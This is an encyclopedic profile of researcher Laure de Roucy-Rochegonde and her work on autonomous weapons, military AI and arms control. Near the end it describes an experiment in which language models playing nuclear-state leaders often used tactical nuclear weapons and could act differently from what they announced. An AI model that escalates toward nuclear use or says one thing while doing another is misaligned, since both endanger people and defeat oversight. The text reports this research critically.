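# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde: education, career at IFRI and main publications

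## Education, doctoral research and posts

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who works on autonomous weapons, the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and international talks on arms control. Since February 2024 she has directed the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), a Paris think tank. IFRI's current biography of her, *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*, lists her research areas as AI governance, international negotiations, the ethical and legal issues of emerging technologies, and military applications of AI.

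De Roucy-Rochegonde published her earlier work as Laure de Rochegonde, a name she still used in May 2022. It appears on the cover of *Deus ex machina* (2022), her study of autonomy in weapon systems, though IFRI's website now credits the study to de Roucy-Rochegonde. Her author page on Cairn.info, a portal for French-language journals, still lists nine articles under the older name, the latest a review of Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot* from the winter of 2021. Her first book, *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* ("War in the age of artificial intelligence", 2024), was published under the newer name.

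IFRI has employed her for most of her career. Thierry de Montbrial founded the institute in 1979. It answers to no government department, chooses its own subjects, and brings researchers together with political decision-makers. In 2022 it was legally an association of recognized public utility; it now calls itself a foundation. Its money comes largely from private donors, both companies and individuals, and in 2026 it has more than 90 French and international companies and organizations as partners.

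### Training and arrival at IFRI

De Roucy-Rochegonde took her bachelor's degree at Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris, and spent one year of it in the War Studies Department at King's College London. She also holds a master's degree, which IFRI lists as public policy in her current biography but listed as public affairs, with a specialization in security and defense, in an older one published under her earlier name.

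She then worked as a junior editor at Roland Berger, a strategy consulting firm, before moving to IFRI's Security Studies Center. IFRI has given two dates for her start there. The older biography and the author note in the May 2022 study give 2019. The current biography dates her work as a researcher at the center from March 2020, as does the note accompanying Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war* (2025), a talk for the medical aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

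At the Security Studies Center, she studied the regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and international negotiations on the control of advanced arms. The older biography also lists disarmament diplomacy as an interest. IFRI's current account of the same years is broader, covering military applications of AI, arms control and "normative conflict" (disputes over which rules should bind states).

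### The doctorate

Alongside this post, she prepared a doctorate in political science at the Center for International Research (CERI), which Sciences Po runs jointly with the CNRS, the French national research body. In both places she worked on the regulation of autonomous weapons and on arms control negotiations. She was still a doctoral student when the May 2022 study came out. IFRI now lists her as a doctor of political science and an associate researcher at CERI.

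Her published work of the period touches on legal, technical and diplomatic questions, beginning with the law. They include whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, whether its use would be lawful, and why states have discussed such machines for more than a decade without agreeing on rules for them. The last of these is more a political scientist's question than a lawyer's or an engineer's.

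### The January 2020 essay on "killer robots"

De Rochegonde (2020) asked whether "killer robots" are compatible with international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Her essay, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*, is dated January 20, 2020, and is held in Sciences Po's open archive.

She opened with a remark by Florence Parly, then French minister of the armed forces. On April 5, 2019, while presenting France's strategy on AI and defense, Parly said that "Terminator will not parade on July 14", the date of the national military parade. De Rochegonde took this as an announcement that France had decided not to develop killer robots.

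She used the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which describes such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by a human operator. A person may still switch the weapon on and send it out, but no longer chooses the target or orders the shot. The definition therefore excludes drones whose pilots do both from a distance, and missiles that steer themselves toward a target someone has picked for them.

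Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, de Rochegonde wrote that lethal autonomous weapons systems "do not exist yet", although advances in AI and robotics were bringing them closer. That statement has dated. When MSF's research team presented her October 2025 talk with her IFRI colleague Amélie Férey, it described autonomous weapons that identify and fire on targets without human intervention as one of the realities of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

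### What France refused in 2019

Parly explained the reasoning behind the Terminator line in an opinion article. Parly wrote that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control. Such systems, the minister argued, are contrary to French principles and of no operational interest to a state whose forces obey international law. Parly promised that France would not deploy any, but warned that irresponsible states might build them or armed groups might get hold of them, and gave this as a reason for France to rally other countries to its position.

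The refusal is firm, but Parly was describing only machines that are both fully autonomous and beyond any human control. That excludes a weapon that finds and tracks targets by itself while an officer watches and can call it off. France could therefore renounce killer robots and go on automating much of what its weapons do.

In a 2020 report, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, placed the debate on LAWS within a general growth of autonomy in weapons, including partial autonomy. It had no doubt that more autonomous lethal systems would appear in the near future, and it expected progress to differ between air, land and sea. In her 2022 study, de Rochegonde urged the French forces to adopt as fast as possible the technology for automating certain functions, which is consistent with the 2019 position so long as a human keeps control.

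### The talks in Geneva

States discuss her subject, autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. Pressure for a ban on these "killer robots" was building before the treaty's members took up the matter. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing against the weapons, and later published papers calling for new law. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) records that autonomous weapons reached the CCW's agenda in 2013. Three meetings of experts followed in Geneva between 2014 and 2016.

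The same four themes dominated all three, according to *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), an account of the negotiations:

- definition, or which weapons the talks are about;
- human control, or how much of the decision a person must keep;
- responsibility, or who answers for an unlawful attack;
- legal review, the check a state makes on whether a weapon is lawful.

The first of these caused particular impatience. At the 2016 meeting, Canada objected that debating the meaning of autonomy without context was not useful, and many states wanted to move on to something more concrete. The American definition illustrates the difficulty. If only weapons with no human in the decision count, states are negotiating about something few people thought existed in 2016. Including partial autonomy extends the talks to weapons that armed forces already own and do not intend to give up.

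By 2020 the CCW was still the forum for the subject but had produced no arms control rules specific to LAWS. That left only existing law, which raised the question in de Rochegonde's title. Several governments also raised it in 2019 and 2020, stressing that they needed more focused work on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. SIPRI began a one-year project on the matter in early 2020, at about the time her essay appeared.

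### Whether such weapons can be lawful

The argument rests mainly on three principles of humanitarian law. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and to call it off if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed.

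The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, found that the three principles pose different difficulties for a machine. It accepted that a well-designed system, programmed to strike only military targets, could respect distinction. It was much more doubtful about proportionality, which requires a judgment based on values and on a reading of the particular situation. Numbers and technical indicators cannot replace these, so the assembly held that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable. For precaution, it required that the weapon behave predictably and that its users be able to adjust or cancel its effects.

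On this view, better engineering could eventually solve the first problem but not the second, because the assembly objects to handing over the judgment at all, however good the sensors. A soldier or commander can be made to explain a decision and can stand trial for it. That remains true even if, as a supporter of autonomous weapons could argue, human soldiers also misjudge proportionality, often under fire and with poor information. SIPRI devoted a full chapter of its study to the responsibility of states and the criminal responsibility of individuals, and concluded in favor of retaining human responsibility.

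In *Deus ex machina* (2022), de Rochegonde wrote that there are doubts about whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and named precaution, distinction and proportionality. This wording is cautious and stops short of calling the weapons unlawful. She also raised doubts about the right to life and respect for human dignity. These are a different kind of objection, because a weapon might hit only lawful targets and still offend against dignity if it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person should die. Compatibility with the law of war is again among the questions in the publisher's summary of her 2024 book.

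### Director and teacher

In February 2024, she left the Security Studies Center's research staff to take over the Center for Geopolitics of Technology. Presses universitaires de France published the book that October. The new post widened her field beyond weapons to include subjects such as the international governance of AI and data centers' electricity use.

As a doctoral student, she was a teaching assistant on several Sciences Po courses. She now teaches the ethics of war and arms control at Sciences Po and the University of Paris-Panthéon-Assas.

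## Studies written at the Security Studies Center, 2021 to 2022

De Roucy-Rochegonde's longest work from these two years is *Deus ex machina*, the study of autonomy in weapon systems that IFRI published on May 24, 2022. She wrote it for the Observatory on Future Conflicts, a program that IFRI and the Foundation for Strategic Research run for the headquarters of the French army, navy and air force. A study of online influence for the same program came out in 2021, and a paper on defense finance followed in September 2022. Cairn.info also lists her reviews of *I, Warbot* and Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics*, published in the journal *Politique étrangère* in 2021.

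De Roucy-Rochegonde argued that the French forces needed autonomous technology, but she disagreed with people who expected it to rescue armies that were shrinking while the public tolerated fewer deaths. The title refers to the crane that lowered a god onto the ancient stage to rescue a hopeless plot.

### Automation and autonomy

She began with the killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In November 2020, news media reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had assassinated him, but a human operator had controlled the machine gun remotely. AI helped with the aim by correcting for the delay in the video link, the speed of the car and the recoil.

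De Rochegonde considered a machine automated if it can travel by itself from one point to another, and autonomous if it can also respond to an obstacle by avoiding it, finding its way again or choosing a new route. She placed automation and autonomy on a continuum because both rest on ordinary computer programming and the machine always carries out a specification that people wrote.

She also classified weapons by the human's role. A person "in the loop" takes part in each decision to fire. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts alone and can take over at any time. A person "out of the loop" has no control, and only this last case met her strict definition of autonomy. The two tests can give different results, since a robot that finds its own way around obstacles but leaves the decision to fire to a human passes the first and fails the second.

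Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy, drew up a finer scale, which she reproduced.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Obeys remote commands | Steers, aims and fires |
| L1 | Copies the operator's movements and fire | Acts first |
| L2 | Picks its path and suggests targets | Sets the route, chooses targets, authorizes fire |
| L3 | Moves by itself and proposes targets | Authorizes fire |
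| L4 | Selects targets and fires | Can switch it off or take over |
| L5 | Selects targets and fires | Cannot take over |

Berthier judged that every military power, and even some armed groups, had mastered the technology for levels L0 to L2. The higher levels existed mostly as research demonstrators.

### A mine-clearing system and a sentry gun

French doctrine grades a weapon's automation separately for navigation, observation, analysis of the situation, aiming, advice on whether to fire, and the decision to fire. A single weapon can therefore be highly automated in one function and entirely manual in another.

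The French navy's future mine-clearing system, SLAM-F, shows how this works. Sailors stay on shore or on a ship outside the danger area and send in surface and underwater drones. The drones steer and avoid obstacles by themselves, while software looks for mines in the sonar images. Autonomy is especially useful because communication links are hard to maintain in deep water. The navy plans to replace all its current mine-warfare vessels with the system and use it to keep the way clear for its nuclear missile submarines. The program avoids most of the moral difficulty because its targets are mines.

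The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has deployed on its border with the North, is harder to classify. De Rochegonde classed it as highly automated, though people often cite it as a killer robot. It can spot a target and decide to open fire, but she wrote that no one had ever used it that way, and it can neither move nor adapt to new surroundings. On Berthier's scale, the gun's firing function is at L3 when it must wait for permission and at L4 when its owner lets it fire under supervision, even though the hardware is the same.

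Later in the study she suggested that French armored vehicles in hostile territory might use fully automated turrets of this kind to eliminate any intruder within a set radius. She added that the crew must know the area very well, to be sure that no civilians or fighters who are out of action are present. Such a turret does not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the crew would have to make that distinction in advance, for the whole time the turret is switched on.

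### Why armed forces want autonomy, and what stands in the way

Machines are politically attractive because they can take losses in place of soldiers and make up for falling troop numbers. The savings are less certain because, although automated systems need fewer people and less training, trials have shown that they are expensive to maintain.

De Rochegonde forecast that speed would matter more in combat, with clashes lasting a few tens of minutes in which very fast missiles and swarms of drones overwhelm the defenses before a human can react. She also argued that a more autonomous drone can carry on with its mission when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The fighting in Ukraine from 2014 had already shown how easily an enemy can cut that link.

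The machines fell well short of what had been announced. By her estimate, fewer than one in five of the land systems under development, and perhaps one in ten, entered service. Russia tested the Uran-9, a small robot tank, in Syria. Its claimed radio range was 3 kilometers, but according to some sources it could hardly go more than 500 meters from its operator.

She identified several technical weaknesses:

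- An enemy can hack the software or feed it corrupted data, and a sticker is sometimes enough to defeat image recognition.
- Engineers cannot always explain how an algorithm reached its result. Soldiers may then distrust the machine, or trust it too much.
- A slight change in circumstances can make a system's behavior deteriorate abruptly, which engineers call the cliff effect.
- Operators who lose their skills may not notice a fault or be able to take over.

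She reported that specialists therefore considered deep learning, in which software learns from large amounts of data, too uncertain for a weapon's critical functions if the software kept learning during a mission. Armies also had too little data to train it well.

She noted the usual doubts about humanitarian law and responsibility, but also presented the opposing arguments. The roboticist Ronald Arkin held that a machine is acceptable if it makes no more mistakes than a human would. The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further and argued that there is a moral duty to use technology that spares soldiers and respects the law of war better than people do. Both arguments depend on measuring and comparing the mistakes of machines and humans, which she did not do for any existing weapon.

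### The French distinction between SALA and SALIA

France distinguishes two classes of weapon. A SALA (*système d'armes létales autonome*) is fully autonomous and can change its own rules for using lethal force, beyond the framework people first gave it. A SALIA (*système d'armes létales intégrant de l'autonomie*) is a lethal weapon that integrates some autonomy. Commanders may let a SALIA decide whether to engage, but only within limits on area, time, munitions and targets. It remains subject to orders and counter-orders, and must report back.

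The Defense Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, held in an April 2021 opinion that using SALA would break the chain of command and violate a constitutional principle on control of the armed forces. It also urged France to develop SALIA so that the country could respond to an enemy that used SALA.

The French definition of full autonomy is much narrower than the American one de Rochegonde used in 2020. A SALIA that chooses among a group of targets its commander has approved could count as autonomous under the American definition but not the French one.

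De Rochegonde supported the distinction and called it imperative to respect the red line. She also wrote that the distinction allowed France to get around the ethical obstacles, by using SALA as a foil, and to join the technological race. She thought SALA, which France was renouncing, unlikely to become technically feasible by 2040. That forecast weakens the committee's case for SALIA, at least insofar as it rests on enemies having SALA.

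### A moratorium or rapid adoption

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (a coalition of nongovernmental organizations) and its allies wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons before they spread. They feared that leaders would go to war more readily if it killed fewer people and cost less money, that operations would become too fast for people to follow, and that no one would be held accountable for crimes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed a ban in 2018. AI researchers and company heads, including Elon Musk, warned in an open letter of an almost inevitable arms race.

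De Rochegonde replied that critics had raised the same alarm over armed drones, but events had not proved that new weapons radically change how wars begin. She argued that competition required France to move quickly. France had fallen behind in aerial drones and must not repeat the mistake, she said. Advances in autonomy build on one another, which favors those who start early, and some adversaries would not accept France's ethical limits. She also worried that diplomats who misunderstood the technology would hold back research, citing the European Union's 2019 decision to exclude autonomous weapons from its defense fund.

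The two sides were partly talking about different weapons. By her account, a ban limited to L5 would not have required France to give up anything. They disagreed about L4, where a person can still intervene but may not have time. Her evidence on the arms race supports her opponents' argument. She described the United States, China and Russia as already racing and advised France to move faster, as the campaigners had predicted states would. Her diplomatic proposal was a political declaration, perhaps a code of conduct, which would be easier to agree on than a treaty but would not be legally binding.

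She argued that the French forces should aim to be the best "fast follower" behind those three powers. She recommended that they build closer ties with universities and private firms, update their 2018 doctrine, and train operators to take over when a system fails. To prevent foreign takeovers, she also recommended supporting companies such as Shark Robotics, whose robot helped fight the Notre-Dame fire. To build trust, she called for explainable algorithms, stronger legal reviews and less use of the word "autonomous". She also urged European states to pool money and training data, since France alone has too little of either.

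### Cyber-influence

De Rochegonde wrote *Cyber-influence* (2021) with Élie Tenenbaum, who coordinated the Security Studies Center's defense research unit. The paper examines how armed forces can deal with online information warfare when much of it lies outside their remit. They argue that digital networks have changed the nature of military influence as well as its channels, because hacking and propaganda are now used together. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, for example, hackers broke into an Armenian news site and posted a fake speech in which the prime minister urged Armenians to flee.

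Their main evidence was a comparison of the United States, Russia, China and the jihadist movement, which were all combining military, political and intelligence work. This came more easily to authoritarian states and extremists than to democracies. They expected AI to produce more convincing fake accounts and videos. Using only a silicone mask, fraudsters had already impersonated the French defense minister Jean-Yves Le Drian on Skype and obtained more than 80 million euros.

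The authors found that France had the technical means for influence work but no body to direct it across ministries. Its most senior military specialists in the field were colonels, while Britain had a brigade. The French force in the Sahel reportedly had 10 people for psychological operations in 2020, compared with 24 in a French task force in Afghanistan ten years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the wars were different. The authors attributed the neglect partly to painful memories of army propaganda in the Algerian war. They called for a dedicated interministerial body, a higher standing for influence in the forces, and more work with companies and volunteers.

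The military moved quickly. *France unveils a Cyber Influence Warfare doctrine* (Kolesnyk, 2021) reported that Parly and General Thierry Burkhard presented a doctrine for online influence operations on October 21, 2021. Colonel Bertrand Boyer wrote for CyberCercle (2025) that influence became France's sixth strategic function in 2022 and that the forces have since been building a joint capability for it. Coordination has also improved. A report by the Assemblée nationale lists an operational committee against information manipulation. Political direction is less settled. The Assemblée nationale's defense committee heard that the official concept of influence was still rather vague.

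### European standards and defense finance

In *« Don't Bank on the Bombs »*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2022) asked whether Europe could build a sustainable economy and strengthen its defenses at the same time. The title plays on that of an annual report by PAX, a campaign group that names the banks financing nuclear weapons.

Three European projects worried arms companies. The green taxonomy, a list of activities that count as environmentally sustainable, initially left defense out. A proposed ecolabel for savings products would have excluded firms earning more than 5% of their revenue from conventional arms and combat equipment. A planned social taxonomy was the harshest, since its experts at first grouped weapons with gambling and tobacco. After protests, they narrowed the exclusion to weapons banned by treaty, such as cluster munitions.

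The paper's main concern was that banks would go further than the rules required. A parliamentary inquiry had reported that banks refused accounts to small defense firms, even for products such as bulletproof vests. The paper gives no count of these refusals, and its example of Thales, a large arms company with a good sustainability rating, suggests that small firms suffered most. It offers a plausible explanation for the banks' caution. European defense sales came to about 180 billion euros a year, against more than 420 billion for agriculture, so a bank could avoid a scandal without losing much business.

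Public money could not fill the gap. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde put the European Defence Fund's 7.9 billion euros at 5% of the industry's sales, but that sum covers seven years. Split evenly, it comes to less than 1% a year, which strengthens their point. They warned that depriving European firms of credit would push governments toward foreign suppliers under looser environmental rules. They proposed a joint plan for defense and sustainability, and discussed a state-backed savings account for defense.

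By April 2025, European investors were warming to defense, according to a headline on a reading list from PRI, a network for responsible investment, but "Article 9", the EU's strictest category of sustainable fund, was still out of reach. That month, in *Sous le feu des normes*, Férey (2025) again examined how to regulate European defense without disarming it. The rules remain in dispute. IRIS (2026), another Paris think tank, suggested that sustainable finance frameworks may have to change to recognize security as a condition of sustainability.

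## The 2024 book and two articles on artificial intelligence in war

In 2024, de Roucy-Rochegonde published *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 342-page book subtitled *Quand les machines prennent les armes* ("When machines take up arms"). It is about robots that can use force on their own, whose regulation she had studied for her doctorate. According to the publisher's summary, she asks whether people can fully control such machines, and how the machines affect their users, the adversaries who face them and the relationship between attacker and attacked. She also asks whether they alter relations between states, or the bond between a state and its citizens. A French defense ministry library catalogs the book under both military robots and the moral aspect of war.

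She discussed several of the same questions in two articles for *Politique étrangère*, IFRI's journal. The first came out in September 2024, weeks before the book, and the second in September 2026.

### Ukraine and Gaza

*From Ukraine to Gaza* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024) compares how the Ukrainian and Israeli armies use AI. Ukraine uses it to offset Russia's advantage in troops and weapons, while Israel uses it to reinforce its existing technological lead over Hamas.

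The Ukrainian weekly *Dzerkalo Tyzhnia* counted ten military uses of AI in Ukraine, including supply, cybersecurity and soldiers' health. The two authors focused on drones and the data they bring back. AI keeps jammed drones on their missions and sorts through more images than people could watch. In 2009, the CIA thought it would need 24 years to view everything American drones had recorded in Afghanistan and Iraq. In Ukraine, neural networks combine drone video, satellite images and photographs from the ground to speed up the search for Russian soldiers and equipment.

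American companies supplied some of this technology. Alex Karp, the head of the data analysis firm Palantir, went to Kyiv in June 2022 and offered its services for free. The Ukrainian army uses Skykit, a mobile intelligence center that runs on Palantir software. It analyzes satellite images and draws up strike plans without contact with the chain of command. The authors noted that the companies benefited too, because they obtained battlefield data, improved their public image and could advertise their products as "Tested in Ukraine".

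In Gaza, the Israeli army has software that maps tunnels and identifies buildings that may have a military use. The magazine +972 revealed two more programs, used to target people. Lavender estimates how likely a Gazan is to belong to an armed group. It compares the person's communications, such as frequent changes of phone number, with those of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a targeted person comes home, so that soldiers can strike the building even though civilians may be inside.

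Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde found the method unsound. Journalists, human rights activists and displaced people who had picked up any phone they could find also matched the pattern. Some people came under suspicion because they shared a militant's name. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10%, but officers spent only 20 seconds checking each person, so they had little chance of catching mistakes.

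The 20-second figure comes from the investigation by +972 and the Israeli site Local Call. It is not an average, as Local Call's editor, Meron Rapoport, said that the check took no more than 20 seconds "in some cases". The French original, *De l'Ukraine à Gaza* (2024), states in its abstract that the time for decisions to fire was shrinking to a few seconds. In 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde put the time Lavender's operators had at a few tens of seconds, which is still little time to examine someone's phone records.

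The authors concluded that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. In *Deus ex machina* (2022), de Roucy-Rochegonde had put more trust in human control, arguing that France must keep it while automating quickly.

They called for urgent regulation because AI had made the use of force faster and much more widespread, and had given it an appearance of rational justification. They did not say what the rules should contain. The diplomacy they described is mainly about autonomous weapons. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it proposes a target and a person approves the strike, so a treaty that banned only weapons without human control would not affect it.

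### The case for continuity

Two years later, in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) asked whether AI changes the nature of war or only its character. Her article appeared in *De la (nouvelle) guerre* (2026), a journal issue on how new technologies and the companies behind them affect war.

The distinction goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. He held that war is by nature an act of violence that serves a political purpose, and that the friction of real events always disturbs it. War combines the passions of the people, the reason of political leaders and the "free activity of the soul" with which a commander seizes an opportunity. Its character is the form it takes in a given period and with given technology.

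Recent events had made the question more pressing. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in history, Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. In June, a Ukrainian drone maker revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier.

De Roucy-Rochegonde nevertheless set out the case for continuity in warfare in full. The war in Ukraine is one of attrition, with trenches, barbed wire and artillery duels. Drones make the front line as deadly as machine guns and artillery made no man's land in 1916. The American strategist Peter W. Singer had compared current conflicts with the Spanish Civil War, in which both sides dug trenches while tanks, radios and aircraft were beginning to appear. She pointed out that the comparison can be turned around, because if wars still look so familiar despite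 AI, AI may be less transformative than people think.

Killing at a distance also has a long history. The bow, the crossbow, artillery, aircraft and drones each moved fighters farther from their targets, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council tried to ban the crossbow as hateful to God. Later writers predicted that the machine gun would make attacks impossible, that aircraft would win wars without ground troops and that the atomic bomb would make war obsolete. On the continuist view, they were all wrong because war remained an attempt by two sides to impose their will by force for a political end. AI gathers and ranks information for the people who fight, but has no part in the political choice to go to war.

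### The case for rupture

De Roucy-Rochegonde objected that this view treats technology as neutral. She argued that AI also changes who fights and what they fight for, beginning with the role of private suppliers. Traditionally, the state decided what it needed, industry built it and the armed forces used it, but software companies now develop products at the front within months. On March 4, 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, after a dispute over the limits it set on military use of its models. She concluded that a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability.

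The publisher of *AI, Automation, and War* also describes a "military-tech complex", which it expects to be as powerful as the military-industrial complex of the last century. But Hegseth's response can equally support the continuists' view, since a government used its power against a supplier that refused its terms.

She next argued that AI-enhanced weapons are spreading to armed groups, which weakens the state's monopoly on organized violence. Ten such groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used drones in attacks in 2025. However, many drones need no AI, so these figures don't directly measure the spread of AI-enhanced weapons. Her other example involves AI directly. A Cambridge research program reported in July 2026 that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, was systematically using AI for purposes ranging from propaganda to making explosives.

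She then considered war without combatants. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated in 2024 that 25 to 30% of American forces would be robotic by 2039. France's Pendragon project aims to give the army its first robotic combat unit by the summer of 2027, with about 15 ground robots and 60 drones. Clausewitz described war as a duel in which two wills test each other amid danger and physical effort. De Roucy-Rochegonde doubted that this description could still apply if machines faced the danger. However, Milley's forecast would leave at least 70% of American forces human, so it does not imply war without combatants.

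Her last argument concerned speed. In their campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, the United States and Israel hit more than 900 targets in 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds. They had the help of the Maven Smart System, which links intelligence to decisions to fire. The average does not measure how long anyone spent checking each target, since several teams can work at once and prepare targets in advance.

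### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. De Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that it killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. She reported that Amnesty International had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had identified as outdated. She thought the strike showed how trust in a machine can replace checking the facts.

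Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) supports only part of this account. Satellite images showed that by 2016 walls had separated the school from a neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound. Because the strike hit the school building directly, Amnesty was concerned that US forces "may have relied on outdated intelligence". It could not confirm the Iranian authorities' toll of 168, which included 66 boys and 54 girls. By that count, schoolgirls were not the majority of the dead. In September 2026, YAC News reported in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 156 or more.

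Amnesty noted that a US commander had confirmed using AI to process data during the campaign, and it asked investigators to examine AI's role. It did not find that AI had chosen the school or missed the error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, said that a US inquiry was reportedly considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or both. Officials had called the AI explanation unlikely.

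Later reports also point to a failure to update or check records. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, wrote that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Sgourdou (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, wrote that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the database. If they did, overconfidence in software could explain it, but people also ignore warnings when no AI is involved.

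### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

No war has yet set two powers with equally advanced AI against each other, so de Roucy-Rochegonde describes a hypothetical one. Each side's system would treat the other's adjustments as a threat and respond at once. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had several days to hesitate and back down during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but future leaders might have only minutes or seconds. Any side that stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage.

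Her evidence for this was an experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

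The models' records differed considerably, as these shares of each one's games show.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

De Roucy-Rochegonde reported that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% strategic nuclear threats. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of games, and he defines signaling as alerts, posturing and demonstrations that stop short of using the weapons. Her figures are still compatible with the rates in the table, which count each player separately, because her totals include any game in which either side took the step. She also wrote that models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike in only 18% of cases, which matches Payne's finding for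 actions at or above the tactical threshold.

She wrote that the machines treated nuclear weapons as an instrument, without any thought for the moral threshold, which goes further than Payne's results. Payne found that the nuclear taboo failed to stop escalation, but he also found that all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a different kind of step, and that ethical concerns appeared throughout GPT-5.2's reasoning. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme.

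The experiment supports her concern about time pressure better than her concern about speed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, but the deadlines were set in turns rather than real time. No humans played, so the results do not show whether people would have been more restrained in the same scenarios.

Payne's games also count against one of Roucy-Rochegonde's arguments for rupture, that uncertainty seems hardly compatible with planning by algorithm. Payne built accidents into the game, and they occurred in 86% of matches. The models also often misjudged each other, which he had not built in. He took these results as support for Clausewitz's view that friction and uncertainty are part of war.

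### How AI might change war by changing people

De Roucy-Rochegonde suggested that the debate stalls because people consider the nature of war separately from whoever wages it. Clausewitz had defined war as an act of human will. She reasoned that if AI changes human beings, it indirectly changes war.

As operations speed up and data accumulates, the officer who must authorize a strike has too little time to fully understand either the system or the situation in which it is used. Opaque models make this worse. Operators know that a recommendation draws on satellite images or phone intercepts, for example, but not which item led the system to a target. They also tend to accept the system's answer because they believe it can process more than they can, a tendency known as automation bias. The human in the loop may then have little more than a right of veto.

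She expected judgment to weaken with disuse. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a device, and she cited studies in which regular GPS users made less use of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. Something similar plausibly happens to targeting officers, but navigation studies cannot establish that it does.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps, in which no identifiable person can fully answer for the harm. De Roucy-Rochegonde applied this to Minab, asking whether responsibility lay with the operator who authorized the strike, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model or the supplier of the outdated data. She concluded that the only "agent" to have selected the target could not be held legally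 accountable. Her conclusion assumes that an algorithm selected the school, which neither Amnesty International nor Just Security established. Amnesty called for the prosecution of anyone suspected of criminal responsibility if there was enough evidence, and regarded the failure to verify the target as a serious breach of existing law.

Her final argument was ethical. Soldiers' license to kill rests on their own risk of being killed, and robots would remove that shared risk. She also drew on research on drones suggesting that a screen acts as a "moral buffer", making an enemy's death feel less real and therefore easier to cause. In her account, people's judgment erodes as their power grows, their responsibility is diluted, and their will is reduced to approving what a system proposes. She concluded that the nature of war is changing, perhaps for the first time in human history.

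### The continuist reply

Other writers see more continuity. Martin Motte, quoted in *Mesure et demesure de la guerre* (2026), holds that there is no war without combat and no combat without combatants, and rejects leaving the fighting entirely to AI-controlled robots. The publisher of *AI, Automation, and War* says AI will not replace human strategic judgment but will help armed forces plan and choose targets faster.

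A continuist can accept much of what de Roucy-Rochegonde says about soldiers and still reject her conclusion. An officer who approves targets without thinking is still carrying out a policy that a government chose. Clausewitz's definition requires a political purpose, but does not require everyone serving it to use good judgment. Her own account of Lavender fits this reply, since popular passion and political choice both still played a part. In 2024, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde linked the hasty checks to the pressure in Israel to hit back fast and hard after October 7, and wrote that AI had made an already questionable targeting doctrine look rational.

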